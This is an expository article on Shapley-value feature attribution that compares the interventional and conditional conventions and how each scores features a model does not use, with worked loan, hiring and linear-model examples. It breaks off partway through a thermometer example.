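# Features with no interventional effect and the debate over indirect influence in feature attribution

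## Features, predictions and Shapley values

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's inputs, called features, and giving each a score for its contribution. Many of these methods compute the scores with the Shapley value, a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture.

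Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a model that uses income and postcode but not race. The city is segregated, so an applicant's race helps predict their postcode, and hence their score. One could argue that race should receive no credit for the score, because changing the race on the form would not change the score. One could also argue that race should receive some credit, because it carries information about the score and an explanation that gives it zero might wrongly reassure an auditor. Each position matches a standard way of computing Shapley values.

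Here, a model is a function $f$ that turns a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ into a number, such as a credit score or a probability of default. The explained input, which many papers call the "explicand", is the case whose prediction we want to divide among its features. This requires a point of comparison, because an income can only raise a score relative to some other income. The usual choice is the average prediction $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, where $X$ is a case drawn at random from the data. We then divide $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, the difference between the prediction for the explained input and the average.

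Two features are statistically dependent if learning the value of one changes the probabilities for the other. Each is then a proxy for the other, as race and postcode are in the segregated city. Dependence is broader than correlation in the textbook sense, which measures only straight-line relationships. If $X_1$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and $X_2$ is its square, their correlation is zero even though $X_1$ completely determines $X_2$. Much of the literature uses "correlated" to mean "dependent", as Merrick and Taly (2019) admit in a footnote to *The Explanation Game*.

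### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that assigns a worth $v(S)$ to every coalition $S$ of players, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose Ana alone would earn the company 10, Ben alone 20, and the pair together 50. The problem is to decide how much of the 50 is due to Ana.

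A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the worth that the player adds by joining it, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. Ana's is 10 if she arrives first and 30 if Ben is already there. The Shapley value averages over the possible orders of arrival, so Ana gets 20 and Ben, by the same sum, gets 30. For two players the formula is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big],$$

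and for $n$ players it is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before player $i$. Hart, in *Classical Cooperative Theory II*, pictures the players entering a room one by one in random order, each collecting whatever their entry adds. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, similarly described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

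Plenty of other rules would also share out the 50. The case for this one rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to $v(N)$, the worth of everyone together.
- Symmetry: if two players add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get the same value.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if one adds two games together, coalition by coalition, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of that player's values in the two.

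Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all of these axioms. Hart sketches why. Take any group $T$ and the simple game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all of $T$ and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ add nothing, so they get zero, and the members of $T$ are interchangeable, so they split the 1 equally. Every game is a weighted sum of these simple games, so additivity determines the values in every other game. Shapley stated three axioms, with the null-player condition included in efficiency (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*). The null-player axiom concerns only the game $v$. Some authors unfortunately call it "dummy", a word others use for the requirement that a feature the model does not use should get zero.

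### From a model to a game

To apply Shapley's theorem to a model, one must first define a game in which the features are the players. This requires a value function, a rule that defines the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. When every feature is known, the output is simply the prediction $f(x)$, and when none is known, it is the average prediction. (Strictly, one subtracts the average from every value so that the empty coalition is worth zero, but the subtraction cancels out of every marginal contribution.) When only some features are known, one must choose how to handle the missing ones, because a credit model, for example, cannot run on a postcode with its other inputs blank.

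One could fill the blank with a fixed baseline value, or with values drawn evenly from the feature's whole range, and some methods do. Two conventions dominate, though, and the dispute is between them. Write $x_S$ for the known part of the explained input and $X_{\bar S}$ for the remaining features of a randomly drawn case. The conditional convention draws the unknown features from their distribution given the known values:

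$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, restate this as a procedure on a data table. The procedure keeps only the rows that match the explained input on every known feature, then averages the model's predictions over those rows.

The interventional convention draws the unknown features from their ordinary joint distribution and ignores the known values:

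$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

On a data table, this means overwriting the known features in every row with the explained input's values, leaving the other columns unchanged, and averaging the predictions for the altered rows.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, illustrates the contrast with a small table, and a similar table works for the loan model. In this example, the score equals income in thousands, plus 20 if the postcode is North. There are four applicants, and the first is the input being explained. So far only the postcode is known.

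| Applicant | Postcode | Income | Score | Conditional average | Interventional average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (explained) | North | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | North | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | South | 30 | 30 | row left out | 50 (postcode set to North) |
| 4 | South | 20 | 20 | row left out | 40 (postcode set to North) |
| Average | | | 50 | 75 | 60 |

The conditional average uses only the two Northern applicants and is 75. The interventional average uses all four applicants, but relabels the two Southerners as Northerners while keeping their low incomes, and is 60. If instead only the income of 60 is known, the conditional average is 80, because only applicant 1 has that income, and the interventional average is 70.

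Putting these numbers into the two-player formula gives the postcode 12.5 and income 17.5 under the conditional convention, compared with 10 and 20 under the interventional convention. Both pairs add up to 30, the gap between this applicant's 80 and the average of 50. The interventional scores follow directly from the model's arithmetic, since the applicant's income is 20 above the average of 40 and the postcode bonus of 20 is 10 above the average bonus. The conditional scores also reflect the dependence between the features. Learning that an applicant lives in the North raises the expected income from 40 to 55, so the postcode gets some credit for income. Learning the income reveals the postcode, so income also gets some credit for the postcode bonus.

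Both sets of scores are Shapley values and satisfy all four axioms, each for its own game. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness theorem is meaningless for explaining models because there are many such games. That is a little harsh, since the theorem still gives a unique set of scores once someone has chosen the value function. But it doesn't help anyone make that choice, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) say in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that it is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

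The disagreement disappears when the features are independent, because knowing some of them then leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. The two formulas therefore coincide for every $S$, and so do the scores. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, checked this on the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ with simulated features of mean zero and an explained input of all ones. Both conventions gave scores of 1, 2 and 3 when the features were independent. When the features were correlated, the conditional convention split credit between the correlated features. Sarpong and Commey write that the two value functions agree *only* under independence. This is too strong, because they agree under any distribution if the model returns the same number for every input. Rozenfeld writes that they agree when features are "uncorrelated", but that condition is too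 weak, as the example of $X_1$ and its square shows.

### The names

The interventional and conditional conventions are also commonly called "marginal" and "observational", respectively. "Marginal" refers to the marginal distribution of the unknown features, which ignores the values of the known ones. This sense of the word is unrelated to the marginal contributions used in every kind of Shapley value.

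"Interventional" comes from the study of causation, where Judea Pearl's notation $do(X_S = x_S)$ stands for setting some variables from outside, as opposed to finding them at those values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, showed that if $Y$ is the model's output, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

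which is the interventional value function. The intervention here is on the numbers that go into the program. It corresponds to typing a different postcode into the form, and what would happen to the applicant's income after a move across town is a separate matter. Chen and colleagues chose "marginal" for their 2022 survey to avoid exactly this ambiguity, but "interventional" has stuck, and *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) prints both names along with the *do* notation.

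*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) uses "on-manifold" for conditional and "off-manifold" for interventional, where the manifold is the region of feature values in which real data lie. Some methods labeled interventional draw each unknown feature separately, which also breaks the dependence among the unknown features. Merrick and Taly treat this as a distinct game. Specialists sometimes mix up the labels, so the formula is a safer guide than the label. For example, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists Sundararajan and Najmi among the users of the observational formulation, whereas Chen and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, listed them as endorsing the interventional one.

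### How the debate began

The confusion goes back to the paper that popularized Shapley values for explaining models, Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and defined SHAP's value function as the conditional expectation. Computing that expectation is hard because it requires a separate distribution of the unknown features for every possible set of known ones, and the number of such sets doubles with each added feature. Averaging over matching rows in the data soon fails as well. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey that hardly anyone in the data will match a height of 5.879 feet, so the average may cover only the input being explained.

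Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed the simplifying assumption that the features are independent, which let them draw the unknown features without regard to the known ones. The conditional and interventional value functions are the same under this assumption, but they can differ when the features are dependent. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose algorithm, then computes the interventional value function, although their definition uses the conditional one. A feature like race in the loan model can get a nonzero score under the definition but gets zero under the value function that KernelSHAP computes.

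Some researchers took the definition as the goal and built better estimates of the conditional expectation. Janzing and colleagues instead argued that the shortcut was conceptually right and the definition wrong. They wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP in what they considered the wrong direction.

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) named the dispute the "indirect influence" debate. They compared the value function that each method's designers had proposed with the one that its algorithm approximates, and found that KernelSHAP was proposed with a conditional value function but approximates an interventional one. They then asked whether a feature should count as an input if changing it alone never changes the output, and whether it matters if that feature is a proxy for one that does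 change the output. In redlining, for example, lenders turn down whole neighbourhoods, so race enters the decision through the address. Kumar and colleagues did not take a side and considered the choice between the conventions a catch-22, because the conditional one requires a further model of how the features are related and the interventional one requires running the model on combinations of values unlike any it was trained on.

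The question is still open six years later. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) uses the conditional convention but declines to call it the only defensible one, reasoning that the two conventions measure different things. Meanwhile, many users get the interventional convention by default, because recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, compute the interventional value function unless the user chooses another option.

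## What it means for a feature to have no interventional effect

In the loan example, changing the race on the form never changes the score. Kumar and colleagues describe such a feature as having "no interventional effect". For a model $f$ that takes $d$ numbers, feature $i$ has no interventional effect if

$$f(x) = f(x') \quad \text{whenever } x_j = x'_j \text{ for all } j \neq i.$$

A feature $i$ has no interventional effect if any two inputs that differ only in feature $i$ get the same output. Such a feature can also be called an "unused feature". Chen and colleagues use the same condition in their dummy axiom, which requires such a feature to score zero.

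Equivalently, feature $i$ is unused if some function $g$ of the other features alone gives the same output as $f$ on every input. This $g$ is $f$ with feature $i$ fixed at 0 or any other value. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define the "global functional null" this way. They measure departures from it by the largest change in output that altering feature $i$ alone can produce.

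The definition applies to the function a model computes, not to its code. A program that returns $x_1 + x_2 - x_2$ reads $x_2$, but $x_2$ is unused because changing it never changes the output. Likewise, a decision tree that splits on postcode doesn't use postcode if both branches return the same score. A feature is used if changing it changes the output for even one input, so a model whose output depends on race only for applicants over the age of 100 still uses race.

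Kumar and colleagues suggest that an unused feature $i$ is perhaps not an input at all, because $g$ gives the same output without it. If the bank deleted the race box from its form, every applicant would get the same score as before. But any credit model can also be described as a function of the applicant's star sign that ignores it. We therefore can't tell from the model's behaviour whether race counts as an input, because that depends on how someone listed the inputs.

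### Other kinds of irrelevance

People call features irrelevant for many reasons, most of which have little to do with whether a model uses the feature. Raskutti and colleagues sort these reasons into kinds of "null importance", by analogy with the null hypothesis in statistics, and classify common fairness criteria the same way. In the table below, $Y$ is the target, the real outcome the model is supposed to predict, such as whether an applicant defaults. $X_{-j}$ is all the features except $X_j$. $R^*$ is the lowest average error that any model of a chosen type can achieve with all the features, and $R^*_{-j}$ is the lowest without feature $j$.

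| Kind of irrelevance | Condition on feature $j$ | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Unused | $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for every $x$ | The model |
| No effect near one input | The same, but only for inputs close to $x$ | The model and the input |
| Zero derivative at a point | $\partial f(x)/\partial x_j = 0$ | The model and the input |
| Independent of the target | $Y \perp X_j$ | The data distribution |
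| No added information | $Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}$ | The data distribution |
| No loss of accuracy when dropped | $R^*_{-j} = R^*$ | The distribution, the type of model and the measure of error |
| No causal effect in the world | $P(Y \mid do(X_j = a))$ is the same for every $a$ | The causal relations in the world |

The last four conditions do not involve $f$. If the bank replaced its model with one that gives everybody a score of 7, every feature would become unused, but the answers in those four rows would stay the same.

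The second and third rows concern the model, but only at or near one input. Suppose a score rises with income up to 100,000 and then stays flat. For an applicant who earns 150,000, small changes in income have no effect, but a fall to 50,000 would lower the score. A zero derivative is an even weaker condition. The function $x^2$ has zero slope at 0, yet any move away from 0 changes its value. Raskutti and colleagues point out that, for suitably smooth functions, an unused feature has no effect near any given input, and a feature with no effect near an input has a zero derivative there, though neither converse holds.

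This matters in practice because some popular methods score features by their derivatives. Raskutti and colleagues examined a small pretrained classifier of handwritten digits using ten images of a zero, five that it classified with the highest confidence and five with the lowest. In the confident cases, the derivatives were close to zero across the image because the output had levelled off near its maximum, even though the classifier must have used some of the pixels. The problem is more extreme for decision trees, whose output is flat everywhere except at the splits.

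A feature's independence from the target does not show that it has no interventional effect on the model. If two fair coins are tossed and $Y$ is 1 when exactly one lands heads, each coin is independent of $Y$, yet a model that predicts $Y$ perfectly must use both. Suppressor variables, which a model uses to cancel noise in another feature, can also be unrelated to the target. The opposite case, an unused feature that predicts the target, drives the indirect influence debate. Raskutti and colleagues simulated this case with a response that depended on three features, each accompanied by a noisy copy that did not enter the response function. Ranking features by their correlation with the response gave the copies substantial importance, while knockoffs, a selection method that compares each feature with a synthetic stand-in, gave them none.

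### No added information, no loss of accuracy

People most easily mistake a feature for unused when it adds no information once the others are known. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal and the target is their average. Someone who knows either feature learns nothing from the other. But the model $f(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ uses both, as Raskutti and colleagues show by comparing $f(0,0) = 0$ with $f(2,0) = 1$. Conversely, a model can ignore something useful. If the bank never built past defaults into its score, past defaults are unused, even if they would help predict the next one.

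Raskutti and colleagues prove that the two conditions coincide in one idealized setting. The target must equal $f(X)$ with no noise. Feature $j$ must still vary over a range of values when all the other features are fixed, and $f$ must vary smoothly enough along that range. These requirements are hard to meet because noise and redundant features are common. Even when they are met, the result covers only inputs that the data can reach. For example, if $X_1$ and $X_2$ never differ by more than 1 in the data, the theorem does not constrain the model's output at $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 0$.

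A feature that adds nothing to the others can still receive Shapley credit. In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) consider a chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$. $X_1$ has variance 1, and each later variable equals the one before it plus fresh noise of variance 1. With all three features available, the best prediction of $Y$ is $X_3$, so the best model doesn't use $X_1$ or $X_2$. Suppose the worth of a coalition is the variance in $Y$ that its members can explain. That is 1 for $X_1$ alone, 2 for $X_2$ and 3 for $X_3$, and a larger coalition explains as much as its best member. $X_1$ adds 1 in the two orders of arrival in which it comes first and nothing in the other four, so its Shapley value is $\tfrac13$. The values for $X_2$ and $X_3$ are $\tfrac56$ and $\tfrac{11}{6}$. Because this game uses the best predictor for each coalition, the $\tfrac13$ measures how much $X_1$ helps predict $Y$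 when $X_2$ and $X_3$ are missing. Zheng and Raskutti conclude that averaging over coalitions measures a feature's contribution, but that detecting redundancy requires a different rule. Their rule replaces the average of a feature's added worth with the minimum, which is zero for $X_1$.

Practitioners often check a feature by dropping it, retraining the model and seeing whether accuracy falls. The result depends on the type of model they retrain. Suppose $X_1$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, $X_2$ is its square, and the target equals $X_2$. Since $X_1$ determines $X_2$, dropping $X_2$ loses no information, and a sufficiently flexible model would remain just as accurate. Raskutti and colleagues note that a linear model nevertheless does worse, because it cannot square its inputs. The best linear model makes no errors when it has $X_2$, but without it predicts $\tfrac13$ for every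 input, with a mean squared error of about 0.09.

Whether dropping a feature raises the error also depends on how error is measured. A feature that affects only the spread of outcomes, not their average, carries information about the target, but dropping it does not raise the squared error of the best prediction.

Retraining also gives a misleading answer when features are nearly identical. In another of the simulations by Raskutti and colleagues, the response depended on the average of each of three pairs of nearly identical features. The drop-and-retrain test assigned little importance to any of the six, because the retrained model could use the other feature in the pair. Permutation importance and integrated gradients, which probe a fixed function without retraining it, assigned these features high importance.

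### No causal effect in the world

The word "interventional" can also lead readers to confuse a model's use of a feature with the feature's causal effect on the target. Suppose exercise lowers the risk of a stroke only by lowering blood pressure. A model that predicts strokes from blood pressure alone does not use exercise, even though taking up exercise would change the risk. A model can also use a feature that has no causal effect on the target. For example, a barometer reading helps to predict rain, but moving the barometer's needle does not cause rain.

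If an experimenter assigns the values of $X_j$ at random, then $X_j$ is independent of the target $Y$ exactly when it has no causal effect on $Y$, as Raskutti and colleagues prove under standard assumptions. This result is about $X_j$ and $Y$, so one would still have to look at the model to find out whether it uses $X_j$.

### Irrelevance to a single prediction

Researchers who explain classifiers with formal logic use "irrelevant" in another sense. They look for a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is an abductive explanation if no smaller part of it also guarantees the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines a feature as relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant if it belongs to none.

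The main example has three features, each 0 or 1. The classifier returns $x_2$ when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ when $x_1 = 0$, so $x_1$ works as a switch. At the input $(1, 0, 1)$ the prediction is 0. Fixing $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ guarantees that prediction, and no other minimal set of features does, so feature 3 is irrelevant to it. The classifier still uses feature 3, because its output depends entirely on $x_3$ when $x_1 = 0$.

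On a domain that contains every combination of feature values, however, a feature is unused exactly when it is irrelevant to every prediction. If a feature is unused, removing it from a sufficient set leaves the set sufficient, so it never belongs to a minimal one. If a feature is used, some pair of inputs differs only in that feature and gets different outputs. At either of those inputs, fixing all the other features does not guarantee the prediction, so every abductive explanation includes the feature.

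Huang and Marques-Silva object that Shapley values do not respect irrelevance. With all eight inputs equally likely, feature 3 gets a score of $\tfrac18$ at $(1,0,1)$, though it is irrelevant there. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such cases exist for any number of features greater than or equal to three. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a more striking example with two features. One version of the model returns 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it returns −5 if $x_2 = 0$ and 3 if $x_2 = 1$. At $(1,1)$, fixing $x_1$ alone guarantees the output, so feature 2 is irrelevant. Yet feature 2 gets a Shapley value of 1 and feature 1 gets zero.

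These examples are correct, but they don't help in choosing between the interventional and conditional conventions, because their features are independent and the two conventions therefore give the same scores. The $\tfrac18$ comes from coalitions in which the position of the switch is still unknown, where learning that $x_3 = 1$ raises the expected output. Whether that is misleading depends on whether one wants to know what guaranteed this prediction or how the model's expected output changes as one learns the features. The vocabulary can also mislead. Huang and Marques-Silva mention "dummy" and "redundant" as synonyms for a variable on which a function never depends, but they are referring to the function that records which sets of features are sufficient for one prediction, not to the classifier.

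Dependence between features also causes trouble for the logical approach. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, consider a classifier that returns 1 when $x_1 = 0$ and 0 otherwise, so feature 2 is unused. Suppose that $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2 = 0$ is impossible, and that one checks sufficiency only on possible cases. Then $x_2 = 0$ guarantees that $x_1 = 0$, and therefore guarantees the prediction. At the input $(0,0)$, the unused feature is an abductive explanation by itself.

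Cooper and Amgoud call this explanation superfluous. To exclude such explanations, they keep only those with the widest coverage. The condition $x_1 = 0$ covers two possible cases and $x_2 = 0$ covers only one of them, so the rule keeps only $x_1 = 0$. But if the two features were always equal, both conditions would cover the same cases and the rule would keep both.

### Two models that agree on all the data

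Suppose a bank holds two records of each applicant's income, $X_1$ from the application form and $X_2$ from the employer, and the two have always matched. The models $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and $g(x_1, x_2) = x_2$ then give the same score to every applicant the bank has had so far. But $f$ doesn't use the employer's figure and $g$ doesn't use the applicant's, so an applicant who exaggerated their income on the form would raise their score under $f$ but not under $g$.

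No analysis of the applicants and their scores could distinguish these models, which have the same accuracy, errors and correlation with every column. For any number $c$, the model $x_1 + c\,(x_2 - x_1)$ also agrees with them on every applicant, and it uses both features unless $c$ is 0 or 1. A single artificial input can separate $f$ from $g$. At $(1, 0)$, $f$ returns 1 and $g$ returns 0.

Applying Kumar and colleagues' definition only to real cases avoids artificial inputs but makes the definition empty. No two real applicants differ in $X_1$ alone, so the condition holds trivially for $X_1$, and likewise for $X_2$, whatever the model. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, make the dependence on the domain explicit by defining a feature as one that can be discarded over a region if any two points in the region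 that agree on all the other features get the same output. Over the real applicants, one can discard either income record from $f$, but not both. Over the whole plane, one can discard only $x_2$. One can discard all the features that are unused on the whole domain together, since changing them one after another never alters the output.

So whether a function uses a feature depends on its behaviour over its whole domain, including inputs that nobody has observed. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, stress that a model can match the true function everywhere on the data, with zero training and test error, and still have drastically different interventional scores because it behaves differently elsewhere. They argue that a model should be characterized mainly by its behaviour on the data. Taken to its limit, this view implies that $f$ and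 $g$ are the same model and that there is no answer to which income record it uses, even though entering two different incomes into the bank's software would reveal it.

Finding out whether a feature is unused requires access to the model itself. For a linear model, it is enough to check whether the feature's coefficient is zero. If one can only run the model and look at its outputs, a single pair of inputs can prove that a feature is used, but no finite number of trials can prove that a feature with infinitely many possible values is unused.

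Computing attribution scores only for real cases does not avoid this problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function of two features whose data lie on a ring. The function varies with feature 1 on the ring, but feature 1 has an interventional score of exactly zero at every point there, because they chose the function's values off the ring so that the contributions cancel.

They also proved that the problem disappears if one examines every combination of values that the features take individually, whether or not those values ever occur together. A feature's interventional score is zero at all of these points if and only if one can discard the feature over all of them. In practice, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores. For the two income records, shuffling would produce rows with mismatched incomes, which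 are the inputs on which $f$ and $g$ differ. The guarantee does not cover values that never appear in a column, so the scores could still miss a special rule for negative incomes.

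## How the two conventions score an unused feature

In the loan example, race gets an interventional score of exactly zero for every applicant. Its conditional score is usually not zero and can be larger than the score of a feature the model uses.

### The interventional score is always zero

Let feature $i$ be unused, and let $S$ be any set of known features that does not include $i$. Then

$$f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}, X_{\overline{S\cup\{i\}}}) = f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \quad \text{for every random case } X,$$

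$$\text{so} \quad v_{\text{int}}(S\cup\{i\}) - v_{\text{int}}(S) = 0 \quad \text{for every } S, \text{ and } \phi_i = 0.$$

The first line holds because the two inputs differ only in feature $i$, which never changes the output. Averaging both sides over the random cases gives the second line. Feature $i$ therefore adds nothing to any coalition, so its Shapley value, which is a weighted average of what it adds, is zero.

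The proof works case by case and assumes nothing about how the features are distributed, so the score is exactly zero whether one fills in the unknown features from a small sample, a single baseline or a uniform distribution. Merrick and Taly treat these choices as members of one family of games and call the property that unused features score zero "Insensitivity". Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, add that deleting an unused feature from the list of players leaves every other interventional score unchanged. The converse fails, since a used feature can also score zero, as one did on the ring-shaped data of Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

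### When the conditional score is not zero

Under the conditional convention, learning $x_i$ can change the distribution from which one draws the other features. As before, let $g$ be the function of the other features that gives the same output as $f$. The unused feature's marginal contribution to $S$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(X_{-i}) \mid X_S = x_S, X_i = x_i\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[g(X_{-i}) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

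This is the shift in the expected output when one learns $x_i$ after learning the features in $S$. If every shift is zero, so is the score. Filom and colleagues prove that this happens when feature $i$ is independent of all the others taken together.

With two features, the only possible shift comes when nothing else is known, because the used feature settles the output by itself. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, work out this case for a detector that uses one measurement of a file, $B$, and ignores a related measurement, $R$. The score of $R$ is half the shift:

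$$\phi_R = \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[g(B) \mid R = r] - \mathbb{E}[g(B)]\big).$$

In the simplest example, from Janzing and colleagues, the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are always equal.

| Known features | Conditional value | Interventional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| $X_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $X_2$ | $x_2$ | $\tfrac12$ |
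| Both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

They differ only when $X_2$ alone is known. Under the conditional convention, learning $X_2$ reveals $X_1$ and hence the output. Under the interventional convention, $X_1$ keeps its ordinary distribution, so the expected output stays at one half. The conditional score of $X_2$ is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big(x_2 - \tfrac12\big) + \tfrac12\big(x_1 - x_1\big) = \tfrac{x_1}{2} - \tfrac14,$$

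where the last step uses $x_2 = x_1$. This is $+\tfrac14$ when both features are 1 and $-\tfrac14$ when both are 0. $X_1$ gets the same score, so the feature that determines the output and the feature that the model ignores share the credit equally. The interventional scores are $x_1 - \tfrac12$ for $X_1$ and zero for $X_2$.

If the model were $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$ instead, the conditional scores would be the same, because the conditional value function averages the model's output only over real cases, where the two models agree. The bank's two income models from the previous section therefore have identical conditional scores for every real applicant, although they use different records.

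This can happen even when the features don't determine each other. Merrick and Taly describe a moving company whose model recommends hiring every male applicant and no one else. The company also records whether each applicant is a good lifter, but the model doesn't use this information.

| Male | Good lifter | Probability | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
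| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The model's average output is 0.9, and its output for a male applicant who lifts well is 1, so his feature scores must add up to 0.1. Under the conditional convention, learning that he is male raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1. Learning that he lifts well does the same, because every good lifter in this population is male. Whichever feature comes first gets the whole 0.1, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.05. Under the interventional convention, setting the lifting feature leaves the expected output at 0.9 because the model doesn't use it, so being male scores 0.1 and lifting scores 0.

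The model recommends a man who lifts poorly just as strongly, and his interventional scores are the same as before. But half of applicants lift poorly, and only 80% of that half are men, so learning that he lifts poorly lowers the expected output from 0.9 to 0.8. His conditional scores are −0.05 for lifting and 0.15 for being male. Someone comparing the two men's conditional scores might conclude that the company rewards strength, even though the model recommends both men equally.

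### Linear models

For a linear model, one can write the conditional score in terms of the correlation. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is $r$, and the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = b\,x_2$. If the features are jointly normal, the expected value of $X_2$ given $X_1 = x_1$ is $r x_1$. The conditional value function is then 0 with nothing known, $r b x_1$ with $X_1$ known, and $b x_2$ whenever $X_2$ is known. The two-player formula gives

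$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\, r b x_1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\, b x_2 + \tfrac12\,(b x_2 - r b x_1) = b x_2 - \tfrac12\, r b x_1.$$

Rozenfeld obtains the same result as a special case of a formula for models that use both features. The interventional scores are 0 for $X_1$ and $b x_2$ for $X_2$. The conditional convention adds $r b x_1/2$ to the score for $X_1$ and subtracts the same amount from the score for $X_2$.

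Let $b = 1$, $r = 0.8$, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0$. The prediction is 0, which is the average, so there is no difference to explain. Both interventional scores are zero, but the conditional scores are $+0.8$ for $X_1$ and $-0.8$ for $X_2$. Learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output to 1.6, and then learning $x_2$ returns it to 0. If $x_2$ is learned first, the expected output stays at 0 throughout. The Shapley value averages each feature's contributions over the two orders, which gives the conditional scores.

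If $x_2$ is 1 instead of 0, the prediction is 1 and the conditional scores are 0.8 for $X_1$ and 0.2 for $X_2$. The unused feature now scores four times as much as the only feature the model uses.

The sign of an unused feature's score can also depend on the population. If the correlation were −0.8, $X_1$ would score −0.8 and $X_2$ would score +0.8 for the same model at the original input $(2, 0)$. Mohseni and colleagues prove that this reversal can occur for any model that uses only one of two features, if learning the unused one raises the expected output in one population and lowers it in the other. It is less clear how often this happens with real malware. For two of their three collections of files, they report only the average absolute correlation between groups of features, which discards the sign.

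Rozenfeld's formula relies on the unstated assumption that the expected value of each feature is a linear function of the other. This is true of jointly normal features but not of every pair. In the earlier example, $X_1$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and $X_2$ is its square. Their correlation is zero, so the formula would give $X_1$ a score of zero in the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$. But $X_1$ determines the output, whose average is $\tfrac23$, so the conditional score of $X_1$ is $\tfrac16$ when $x_1$ is 1 or −1, and $-\tfrac13$ when it is 0.

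### Proxies that score zero

Under the conditional convention, an unused feature can be statistically dependent on the model's prediction and still score zero. With the same two features but the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, the square is unused and carries information only about the size of the output. Learning that the square is 1 rules out an output of 0 but leaves 1 and −1 equally likely, so the expected output is still 0. Because the score responds to changes in the expected output, the square's conditional score is zero at every input. Merrick and Taly's statement that a feature gets a nonzero score whenever it is correlated with the prediction, in the broad sense of statistically dependent, is therefore a little too strong.

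With three or more features, shifts in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose a model returns the true temperature, expressed as a deviation from its average, and its two unused features are thermometer readings. The true temperature and the two thermometers' errors are independent, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The first thermometer reads 0.25 and the second reads 2.

- If nothing else is known, learning the first reading raises the expected temperature from 0 to 0.125. This shift has a weight of $\tfrac13$ in the Shapley formula.
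- If the second reading is already known, the expected temperature is 1, and learning the first reading lowers it to 0.75. This shift of −0.25 has a weight of $\tfrac16$.
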